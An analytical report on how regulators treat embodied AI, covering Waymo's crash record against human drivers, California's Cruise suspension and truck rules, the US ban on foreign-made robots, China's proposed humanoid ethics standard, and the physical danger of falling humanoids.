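Waymo's driverless cars injure people much less often than human drivers do on similar streets, but they have not driven far enough to show that they also kill fewer people. California regulates them more closely than it regulates human drivers, though most of its rules respond to things the cars have done. The state's former ban on heavy driverless trucks is harder to justify.

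### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers without a human driver in several US cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
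|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

These intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human figures as exact, so they understate the uncertainty. The human figures come from police reports, which omit about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human count of injury crashes to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human counts of crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

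Waymo's researchers have also published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87–99%).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, did its own analysis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the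 rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With only 64 Waymo crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% reduction runs from about 60% to 76%.

The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate there was 35% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The results differ partly because IIHS included crashes without injuries and compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. People crash more often in dense districts, so the IIHS comparison may understate Waymo's advantage, but Waymo's result depends heavily on how well its weighting works.

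Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars' safety features explain little of the difference.

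Other drivers seem to cause many of Waymo's remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by someone else. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safe. Other companies don't publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that reports crashes to the federal government, but it can compare only the types of crash, not how often they happen. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much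 snow.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car could avoid one for a long time. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) that 1.10 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2025. At that rate, there would be about three deaths in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

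Suppose that a fleet has driven N miles without a death. If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of such a clean record is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rN)

The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%. That happens when rN equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, so:

upper bound on r ≈ 3 / N

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was below that of human drivers, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports a lower rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the required distance to 294 million miles.

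Waymo was close to that distance in June, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's cars don't appear to have caused either death. But the national rate includes every death, whoever was at fault, so leaving these two out would require leaving similar deaths out of the national rate.

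Each death greatly increases the distance that a fleet has to drive to show that it is safer than the national average:

| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Miles needed to beat a rate of 1.10 | Miles needed to beat a rate of 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 294 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 465 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 617 million |

In March 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. If it kept up that pace after June, it had driven roughly 360 million miles in total by early December. That would be enough only if there had been no deaths.

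The national rate is also hard to compare with a single company's rate. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles. If one of the cars is a Waymo, the company has had one crash in 100 miles, even though nobody drove any worse. Comparing Waymo with the national rate makes it look more dangerous than it is. But the national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, where the risk of death is different.

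Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. Its low rate of serious injuries is a good sign, since many crashes that seriously injure someone could have killed them. That rate would be a misleading guide to deaths only if the cars' rare failures were unusually deadly.

### How safe people want the cars to be

People generally want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, from human-driven vehicles for some participants and from self-driving ones for the others. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the same share of people to tolerate them. Half of the participants hoped for a traffic risk about 100 times lower than the current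 one.

If the same standards apply to injuries, Waymo meets the lower one, because its cars have about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For all police-reported crashes, the IIHS figures imply a factor of only 3.2. Serious-injury crashes are about 19 times rarer, still far from the higher standard of 100.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, who had earlier warned of an overreaction to self-driving cars, ran three studies with 4,566 people for *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). Participants were reluctant to use self-driving cars that did not meet extremely high safety standards. The researchers attribute this to algorithm aversion and to most people's belief that they drive better than average. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, also found that most US drivers rated themselves safer than average. Most wanted self-driving cars to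 be safer than they believed themselves to be, even just to be allowed on public roads.

Some drivers are right to want a driverless car to be more than slightly safer than the average driver before they ride in one. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a sober and attentive driver could be safer in their own car than in a driverless car that only slightly beats the average. But a regulator also has to consider everyone the other drivers might hit. The most useful comparison would be between robotaxis and the drivers they replace, many of whom drive taxis for a living, but Waymo says no public data exist for this.

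These standards are also much stricter than the usual arguments about consent and control would justify. The EPA's adjustment for arsenic in drinking water was only 7%, while participants in these studies wanted self-driving cars to be four or five times as safe. A California law requiring that level of safety would have excluded a car that halved the number of injuries. Participants were not designing a law, though, and some might have accepted a lower standard after learning how many injuries it would prevent.

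### Whom people blame after a crash

People may also hold a driverless car responsible for a crash that somebody else caused. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which more than 5,000 people read about crashes where one vehicle was not at fault. When that vehicle was self-driving, people were more likely to imagine how it could have avoided the crash. They then judged its maker more liable than a human driver, or the maker of an ordinary car, in the same position.

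This is compatible with the earlier finding that people blame an automated car less when its human driver also made a mistake, because a robotaxi has no driver to share the blame.

A crash on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles in July 2026 shows how this could affect news coverage. A local news site headlined its article *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026). But Waymo reported to the federal government that another car had hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck the Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Waymo has an interest in that account, and the police were still investigating. Even so, a reader who saw only the headline would have assumed that the robotaxi was at fault.

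A safe fleet can also look more dangerous as it grows. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled while its crash rate per mile fell. A council that looked only at the number of crashes might restrict the cars while they were getting safer.

### California's suspension of Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

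Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver. It said the cars were not safe enough and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials only the part of the video before the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown them all of it. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

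It made sense to suspend Cruise's whole fleet, because the crash was a signal event and all the cars ran similar software. The suspension may look excessive if judged only by the number of people hurt, and a human driver had caused the first collision. The state also doesn't take away everyone else's licence when one person drives badly. But Cruise could continue testing with a human driver in the car.

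Cruise's disclosures strengthen the case for the suspension, because a regulator that relies on a company's reports can't estimate the danger if it doubts that those reports are complete. The available crash data could not establish how dangerous the cars were either. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of Cruise's reported crashes might have merited a police report, compared with 18–19% for other companies, but Cruise may simply have reported fewer minor bumps. The researchers also lacked adequate mileage data, so they could not calculate how often Cruise's cars crashed.

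Physical form cannot explain the suspension. The DMV let Waymo's robotaxis continue, although they were also driverless cars covered in sensors and drove on the same streets.

### The response to Waymo's incidents

Waymo has had its own failures. In late 2025, Austin's school district complained that its cars kept driving past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened an inquiry.

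These events led some officials to ask for more control, though California did not suspend Waymo. In October 2025, a Waymo killed KitKat, a popular neighbourhood cat in San Francisco, and a city supervisor then called for letting local voters decide whether to allow driverless cars. A ban over that incident alone would have been disproportionate, since human drivers also kill cats and injure far more people per mile than Waymos do.

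The state's new rules, which the California DMV announced on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), deal with more specific problems. Police can now send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, such as by passing a stopped school bus. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an emergency area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it.

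Some of these rules address risks that crash statistics would not show. A robotaxi can block an ambulance without hitting another vehicle, and the delay could kill a patient. Human drivers block ambulances too, but a firefighter can shout at them to move, whereas an empty car needs another way to receive instructions. Rules that apply only to driverless cars can therefore be fair.

The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area, or the weather in which its cars drive. If a car has trouble only in heavy rain, keeping the fleet off the road in that weather would address the danger with much less disruption than a suspension. Companies must also report their mileage, which should make it possible to calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

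The rules are weaker on proving safety in advance. Before a company can apply to carry the public, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. The formula for deaths also applies to other rare events, so 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate was below 60 per million miles. Human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so the test can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver, though it can expose obvious faults. The DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

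### The ban on heavy driverless trucks

Until April 2026, California banned driverless vehicles with a rated weight of 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more from its public roads. The ban is the clearest example of a rule about the size of an embodied AI, but it was based on weight, while the experiments on robot size mostly tested height.

At the same speed, a fully loaded truck of 80,000 pounds has 16 times the kinetic energy of a 5,000-pound car, so a rule based on weight addresses a real danger, unlike one based on a truck's colour or face. But California let human drivers operate equally heavy trucks on the same roads. To justify banning only driverless ones, the state needed reason to think that automation made heavy trucks more dangerous, or at least that nobody could yet tell whether it did.

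Caution was reasonable at first, because Waymo's record with cars is weak evidence of how software handles a loaded truck on a freeway. However, California's complete ban also kept companies from collecting evidence there. Testing with a safety driver would have produced some of it at a lower risk. Texas allowed driverless trucks, and the company Aurora began commercial deliveries there without a driver in 2025.

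California has replaced the ban with a requirement for more testing. Heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase, ten times as many as light ones. Driving even that far without a crash would show only that the crash rate was below six per million miles. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the first permits in August. Both must start with a human safety driver on board.

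The main organised opposition comes from the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers. Days before the DMV issued the permits, the union sued to have the new rules repealed (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports the union's warning that about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs. In the lawsuit, the union also accuses the DMV of neglecting the safety of other road users. The union had earlier supported bills to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

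A truck's size may make the union's safety argument more persuasive to the public. But if public fear of large machines had determined the policy, the DMV would probably have kept the ban.

### The cost of delay

Strict rules can increase deaths if they keep people in more dangerous vehicles. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared two policies in hundreds of simulated futures. One allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other allowed them only once they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

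A simple formula captures the main idea:

harm from delay = (human rate − machine rate) × miles delayed

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo drives about 208 million miles a year. Using its figures for all cities together, a one-year halt would have these costs:

- Injury crashes: (3.77 − 0.67) per million miles × 208 million miles ≈ 645
- Crashes with a serious injury or death: (0.21 − 0.01) per million miles × 208 million miles ≈ 42

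The second figure is close to Waymo's own estimate that it prevents one serious-injury crash about every eight days.

The number of additional deaths from a halt is much less certain because nobody knows the death rate for self-driving cars. If Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths than the 2025 national average, the difference is 0.88 deaths per 100 million miles, and a one-year halt would lead to about two more deaths. If their death rate is no lower than average, a halt would lead to no additional deaths.

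Large estimates of the deaths caused by delay depend on driverless cars being used much more widely than they are now. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025. If driverless cars took over a tenth of that driving and were 80% safer, a one-year delay would result in about 2,900 more deaths. If they were only 10% safer, it would result in about 370. No company could put that many cars on the road at once, so a rule that holds up a small fleet for a year does not result in thousands of deaths immediately. It could result in thousands later if it also delayed the industry's growth by a year.

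The formula assumes that every driverless mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. But robotaxis drive some distance without passengers, and they may attract people who would have taken a train. Waymo replies that crashes would increase overall only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. Waymo's own figures imply a larger margin, since injury crashes would increase only if more than five driverless miles replaced each human-driven mile. But that calculation doesn't apply to passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, because their trips replace no human driving.

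Another objection is that the rate for driverless cars can change. A company may expand into snowy cities or release faulty software, and a delay could give it time to find the fault. Kalra and Groves allowed for improvement, but they assumed that cars improve partly by driving on real roads, which favours early use. A bad crash can also set the technology back, as Cruise's did. Even by the reasoning of people who want driverless cars soon, a short delay might save lives if it prevents such a crash.

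Human driving is also getting safer. The US traffic death rate fell by about 20% between 2021 and 2025, according to NHTSA. Some of the benefit that an estimate attributes to driverless cars might therefore come anyway from safer roads and better ordinary cars. The formula also doesn't account for who gets hurt. It counts a policy that saves ten passengers and kills one pedestrian as a net benefit, even though the pedestrian never agreed to the exchange.

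A rule must also cause a substantial delay to do much harm. A company with 20 test cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could finish one of California's 50,000-mile phases in 25 days. Twenty trucks, each driving 500 miles a day, would need 50 days to cover 500,000 miles. The old truck ban had no such end point, so its potential harm grew for as long as it stayed in force.

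## National rules that single out humanoid and four-legged robots

Recent US and Chinese rules mention humanoid robots by name, but there is little evidence that fear of their bodies led to these rules. The United States has banned new foreign-made models because officials worry about spying, hacking and dependence on imports. China wants to stop people from becoming too attached to humanoids. EU law regulates machines mainly by what they do, although a walking robot's form creates an unusual danger, because the robot can fall on someone.

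### The US ban on new foreign-made robots

Almost every electronic device needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, market or sell it in the United States. On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Equipment on this list can't receive authorisation.

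According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the ban affects only new models. Companies can still import and sell models that the FCC had already authorised, people can keep using robots they own, and federal agencies can buy foreign robots. By law, the FCC can update the list only when national security authorities tell it to. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) says that a group of agencies convened by the White House sent it a determination about robots on July 27.

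The decision applies to much more than robots with legs, and its definition mentions humanoids and four-legged robots only as examples. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the definition covers machines that move along the ground, operate at a distance from a human operator, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. The machines must also have a sensor that perceives their surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. Some news reports nevertheless presented the decision as a ban on robots with legs. eNCA's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad*, for example, describes the newly listed machines as robots that stand on two or four legs.

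The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawnmowers count if they meet these criteria. In August it added that driverless warehouse vehicles may count even if they follow fixed paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The definition has these consequences for new foreign-made machines with a camera and Wi-Fi:

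| Machine | Does the robot ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid or four-legged robot | Yes | It meets every criterion |
| Robot vacuum weighing 4 kg | Yes | It meets every criterion |
| Warehouse vehicle on a fixed path | Possibly | It may still operate at a distance from a person |
| Crawling robot weighing 1.5 kg | No | It is too light |
| Robot arm fixed to a factory floor | No | It does not move around |
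| Self-driving car | No | Connected vehicles are exempt |
| Drone | No | Drones have their own entry on the list |

The ban covers foreign robots, not only Chinese ones. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a robot generally counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and US components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold will rise to 75% in 2029. Makers of robots that count as foreign can ask the Department of War for an exemption.

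### Security, industrial policy and fear as causes

Officials gave two main reasons for the ban. They said foreign governments or criminals could take control of the robots or use them to watch Americans, and that the United States could become dependent on foreign suppliers.

K&L Gates reports that the determination cites three cases, which give the first reason some support. In April 2025, a report identified a possible built-in back door in foreign four-legged robots. That September, researchers or hackers found a way to take over robots from the Chinese company Unitree and scan for others nearby, which could allow an attack to spread from robot to robot. In early 2026, someone found a flaw that gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and floor maps of thousands of household robots. None of these cases depends on how frightening a robot looks, and the 2026 case mainly concerns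 ordinary household machines.

The second reason is partly industrial policy. In ChinaTalk's *FCC's Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule* (2026), Adam Chan, national security counsel at the FCC, calls the choice between security and industrial policy a "false dichotomy", because a country that can't make its own robots is vulnerable. But he says companies seeking an exemption must submit a plan to move production to the United States. As he understands it, the government does not want to grant broad exemptions for production abroad, even to companies that pose no major security risk. Preventing espionage alone would give it no reason to refuse those companies.

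Supporters of the ban also see an industrial aim. In *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, the Foundation for American Innovation infers one from the ban's coverage of all foreign production, and hopes that excluding Unitree will create demand for an American equivalent. In *Tip of the Spear*, Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) describe the Covered List as a tool of "security-driven industrial policy". One of the endorsements the FCC collected came from the Alliance for American Manufacturing, which wants to build supply chains for robots and AI in the United States.

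China has accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to RTHK's *China hits back at US import ban on humanoid robots* (2026). Chan replies that the ban treats all countries alike and that Unitree could open an American factory. However, Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that the ban is widely understood to target China.

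Public fear of robot bodies is the least likely of the three causes. The government had already imposed similar bans on foreign drones in December 2025 and foreign routers in March 2026. On the same day as the robot ban, it also banned new foreign power inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Routers don't look frightening, so officials were willing to impose such a ban without alarm about physical form.

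Fear may still have helped the ban politically. Chan mentions "videos of robots behaving badly" before turning to threats he considers more serious. The FCC's fact sheet also illustrates the new category with humanoids and four-legged robots, not vacuum cleaners, although the rule covers all of them. A ban on foreign humanoids probably sounds more reasonable to most people than a ban on foreign vacuum cleaners.

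### How well the ban fits the danger

The definition of an advanced robotic device fits the risk of spying and hacking fairly well. It is based on the sensors, network connections and mobility that an intruder would exploit, not on legs or a face. The weight limit is less useful against that risk, since a 1.5 kg robot can carry a camera as easily as a 3 kg one. The limit makes more sense as a way to exclude machines too light to hurt anyone.

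Where a robot is made does not reliably show how secure it is. Under the ban, an American robot with a poorly protected camera can be authorised, but a well-protected German robot needs an exemption. Companies can also keep selling models that are already authorised, possibly including some with the flaws that officials cited.

For household robots, the ban may also be disproportionate. The Covered List includes surveillance cameras from particular Chinese companies, such as Hikvision, but not all foreign-made cameras. A new Japanese security camera can therefore be authorised, but a new Japanese robot vacuum with the same camera needs an exemption. A vacuum can move from room to room and map a home, which justifies some extra caution but doesn't explain why its maker should have to plan an American factory.

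Chan defends the ban's bluntness, arguing that a more precise rule could take years to write and that officials would have to keep adding companies as new ones appeared. He also thinks it is cheapest to act while the industry is small. He points to the more than $5 billion invested in drones since the drone ban, although some of that money might have come anyway because of growing military demand.

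His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, raises the possibility that no competitive American robots will replace the Chinese ones, because important parts come almost entirely from China. He also notes that officials hear robot makers such as Boston Dynamics, which welcomed the ban, more easily than the many consumers who may have to pay more. Judging whether the ban is worthwhile would require estimates of both any price increases and the security benefits.

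Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* explains that putting robots on the list blocked the usual process for sending security fixes to existing models, which could have made them easier to hack. The FCC suspended the restriction on security fixes within hours. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that the suspension lasts until at least January 1, 2029.

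In October, the FCC for the first time allowed a company to change the hardware of an already authorised robot, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* identifies the company as Intel, which uses foreign-made robots in its factories. The FCC has also proposed tightening an exception for research and development, so that companies could use it to import only 40 foreign robots instead of 4,000, K&L Gates reports. Many researchers rely on cheap Unitree robots, as Schneider's co-host Aqib Zakaria points out, so the change could hinder American robotics.

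### American bills that name a body type

Some members of Congress have proposed rules that depend more directly on a robot's body. In November 2025, Senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Coons introduced the *Humanoid Robotic Opposure for the Blocking of Obtainment* bill (U.S. Senate, 2025) to reduce security risks from humanoids made in certain countries. In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the GUARD Act, which would make security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries, according to The Washington Times (2026).

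A different proposal with the same abbreviation would stop the Department of Defense from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries. The House passed it in July as part of its annual defence bill. Cleary Trade Watch notes that the proposal applies only to humanoids, not to mobile robots in general. It also exempts industrial robots that are permanently installed in controlled manufacturing environments.

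The proposed ban on humanoids is a poor match for the danger of espionage, because a Chinese four-legged or wheeled robot on a military base could record as much as a Chinese humanoid. Existing limits on military purchases may already cover some of those other machines, which would make their omission less important but also make the new ban less necessary.

The wording doesn't prove that lawmakers feared humanlike bodies. They may have chosen humanoids because Chinese companies are strong in that market, or because a bill about humanoids attracts more attention than one about networked sensors. In either case, the reference to body type would reflect a commercial or security concern.

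### China's proposed rules on attachment to humanoids

China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids on December 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that it is one of nine mandatory standards the ministry has planned. The others cover matters such as electrical safety, chargers and encryption. The ethics standard would apply to humanoids in close contact with people, such as those that look after children or older people, help in the home or serve the public. Its main requirements would be:

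- The robot must identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- It must not encourage people to become emotionally dependent on it.
- It must have a one-touch control for its emotional mode.
- Users must agree in advance to intimate physical contact.
- The robot must encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set time limits.
- It must carry a tamper-proof identifier, so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible.

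According to The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026), the ministry wants to limit "excessive emotional companionship". Its main worry is closer to overtrust, which is nearly the opposite of fear. The ministry also thinks that distorted emotional bonds with robots threaten human dignity, which sounds a little like identity threat. But in the experiments on identity threat, people disliked androids for seeming too human, whereas the ministry worries that people will like humanoids too much.

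Public alarm doesn't seem to have driven the proposal either. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) describes industry experts and regulators calling for clear ethical limits. The Chinese government also wants the industry to grow. In August, the ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to RTHK's *China moots at least 100 standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Stan reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. These companies may hope the standard will reassure customers, and they have an interest in keeping it cheap to follow.

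### Chinese rules for chatbots

The Chinese government proposed rules for emotional chatbots before it proposed rules for humanoid robots, which suggests that humanlike bodies are not its main worry. Reuters' *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human-like interaction* (2025) reports that China's internet regulator published a draft on December 27, 2025, more than 11 months before the humanoid proposal. The draft covered AI services that simulate human personalities and engage users emotionally. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) mentions AI companions and virtual idols as targets.

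That draft had similar aims. Companies would have to tell users that they were dealing with AI, warn them against excessive use and intervene if they showed signs of addiction. The concern about attachment therefore does not depend on AI having a body, although a body may make it more urgent if physical presence deepens attachment, as Perlo and colleagues suggested.

Other parts of the humanoid standard respond to things that only a machine with a body can do. A rule requiring consent for intimate contact, for example, directly addresses a possible harm from robots that help people wash or dress. The rule may still be hard to apply to a person with dementia, who might agree in the morning and be frightened by the same contact in the evening.

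The rule on contact would address the danger better if it covered every robot capable of such contact. A wheeled robot with two soft arms could wash a patient as intimately as a humanoid, but a standard for humanoids might not cover it. The ministry justifies a separate standard by saying that existing ones overlook humanlike interaction and simulated emotion, but a furry robot pet can also simulate emotion. The rules for AI services could cover the pet's conversation, but they were not designed to address its touch.

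It is less clear that the requirements on identity and emotion would prevent dependence. Most humanoids are plainly machines, so their users would learn little from being reminded of it. A reminder would be more useful to users of androids or to people who are easily confused. People can also become attached to something they know is a machine, as some owners of robot vacuums do. A person who depends on a robot for company may be the least likely to switch off its emotional mode, although a relative or carer could do it for them.

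These requirements would probably cost manufacturers little. Lonely people could lose more if companies remove features that comfort them. The ministry wants to limit only "excessive" companionship, so much depends on how regulators define that word.

### Why falling is a real danger

Some differences in form justify different safety rules. A wheeled delivery robot usually stays upright when its motors stop, whereas a two-legged humanoid has to keep adjusting its balance, which engineers call active balance, and may collapse if it loses power, slips or makes a mistake. A robot that relies on active balance can injure someone by falling, even when standing still with its arms at its sides.

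A simple model shows how much energy a fall involves. Suppose that a humanoid's weight is spread evenly along its height and that it topples like a rigid pole, pivoting at its feet. Its centre of mass then drops by half its height:

energy = mass × gravity × height ÷ 2

For a 70 kg robot 1.7 m tall, this gives 70 × 9.8 × 0.85, or about 583 joules. The top of its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). In crash tests, 60 kg delivery robots could cause severe injuries at 11 km/h, when they had about 280 joules of kinetic energy. A humanoid falling from a standstill could therefore release about twice as much energy.

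This is a rough upper estimate for a robot that simply topples. A real robot might bend its knees or put out its arms, and a bystander would absorb only part of the energy. But a child or a seated person is in more danger than a standing adult because the robot falls further before hitting them and is moving faster.

Height matters as well as weight. In a fall, a 35 kg humanoid that is 1.2 m tall would release about 206 joules, roughly a third as much as the larger one. People who feel less safe near a tall humanoid may be responding to a real difference, even if they have never thought about how it balances. The same reasoning suggests less concern about four-legged robots. A 30 kg machine with its centre of mass half a metre above the ground would release at most about 147 joules, and its four feet make it less likely to topple sideways.

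Falling also complicates the usual emergency stop. Cutting the power normally makes a fixed robot arm safer, but it may drop a walking humanoid on the person who pressed the button. A safer design might make the robot crouch or sit before its motors switch off. But this takes time, so it could be the wrong response if the robot is already crushing someone's hand.

### European and international safety rules

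The EU's Machinery Regulation covers these dangers without a special category for humanoids. Manufacturers must make machines stable enough not to overturn or fall during use. An emergency stop must halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. These requirements also apply to forklifts, but they are more difficult to meet for humanoids, which are harder to keep upright.

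The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress that people may feel when they interact with a machine or share a space with it. A manufacturer could respond by making a robot move more slowly near people or keep its arms close to its body. Either change could also reduce injuries, so a rule that takes discomfort seriously need not be mismatched with the physical risk.

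The EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act can both apply to robots with learned software. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess certain machines in which self-evolving machine-learning software performs a safety function, such as stopping before the machine hits a person. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs an independent assessment. A humanoid's maker could therefore have to satisfy both laws, unless later amendments remove the duplication. But the maker of a wheeled robot with the same software would face the same requirements, because both laws depend on what the software does.

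Manufacturers can't tell from a general requirement like "stable enough" which tests a walking robot has to pass. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that actively control their stability. Until engineers agree on tests, the simplest precaution for a warehouse is to keep people out of the area where a humanoid works, but that removes much of the advantage of a robot designed for human spaces.

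The ISO project covers robots that need active balance to stay upright, whether they move on legs, on wheels or by other means. It would include a two-wheeled balancing robot that looks nothing like a person, but not a humanoid torso on a wide, stable base.

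## Do robots draw attention away from AI that has no body?

Several American states now regulate chatbots and the most advanced AI models, so the claim that lawmakers regulate robots and neglect software is wrong for those systems. The claim is more convincing for war, because diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years but have said much less about software that helps people choose targets. That difference may have more to do with whether a person or a machine decides to kill than with what the machine looks like.

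### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Mei Ching Liu (2024), in *Military AI Governance*, traces the popular name "killer robots" to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report subtitled "The Case Against Killer Robots". The organisation launched the Stop Killer Robots campaign the next year, and in 2014 experts met at the United Nations for the first time to discuss the weapons.

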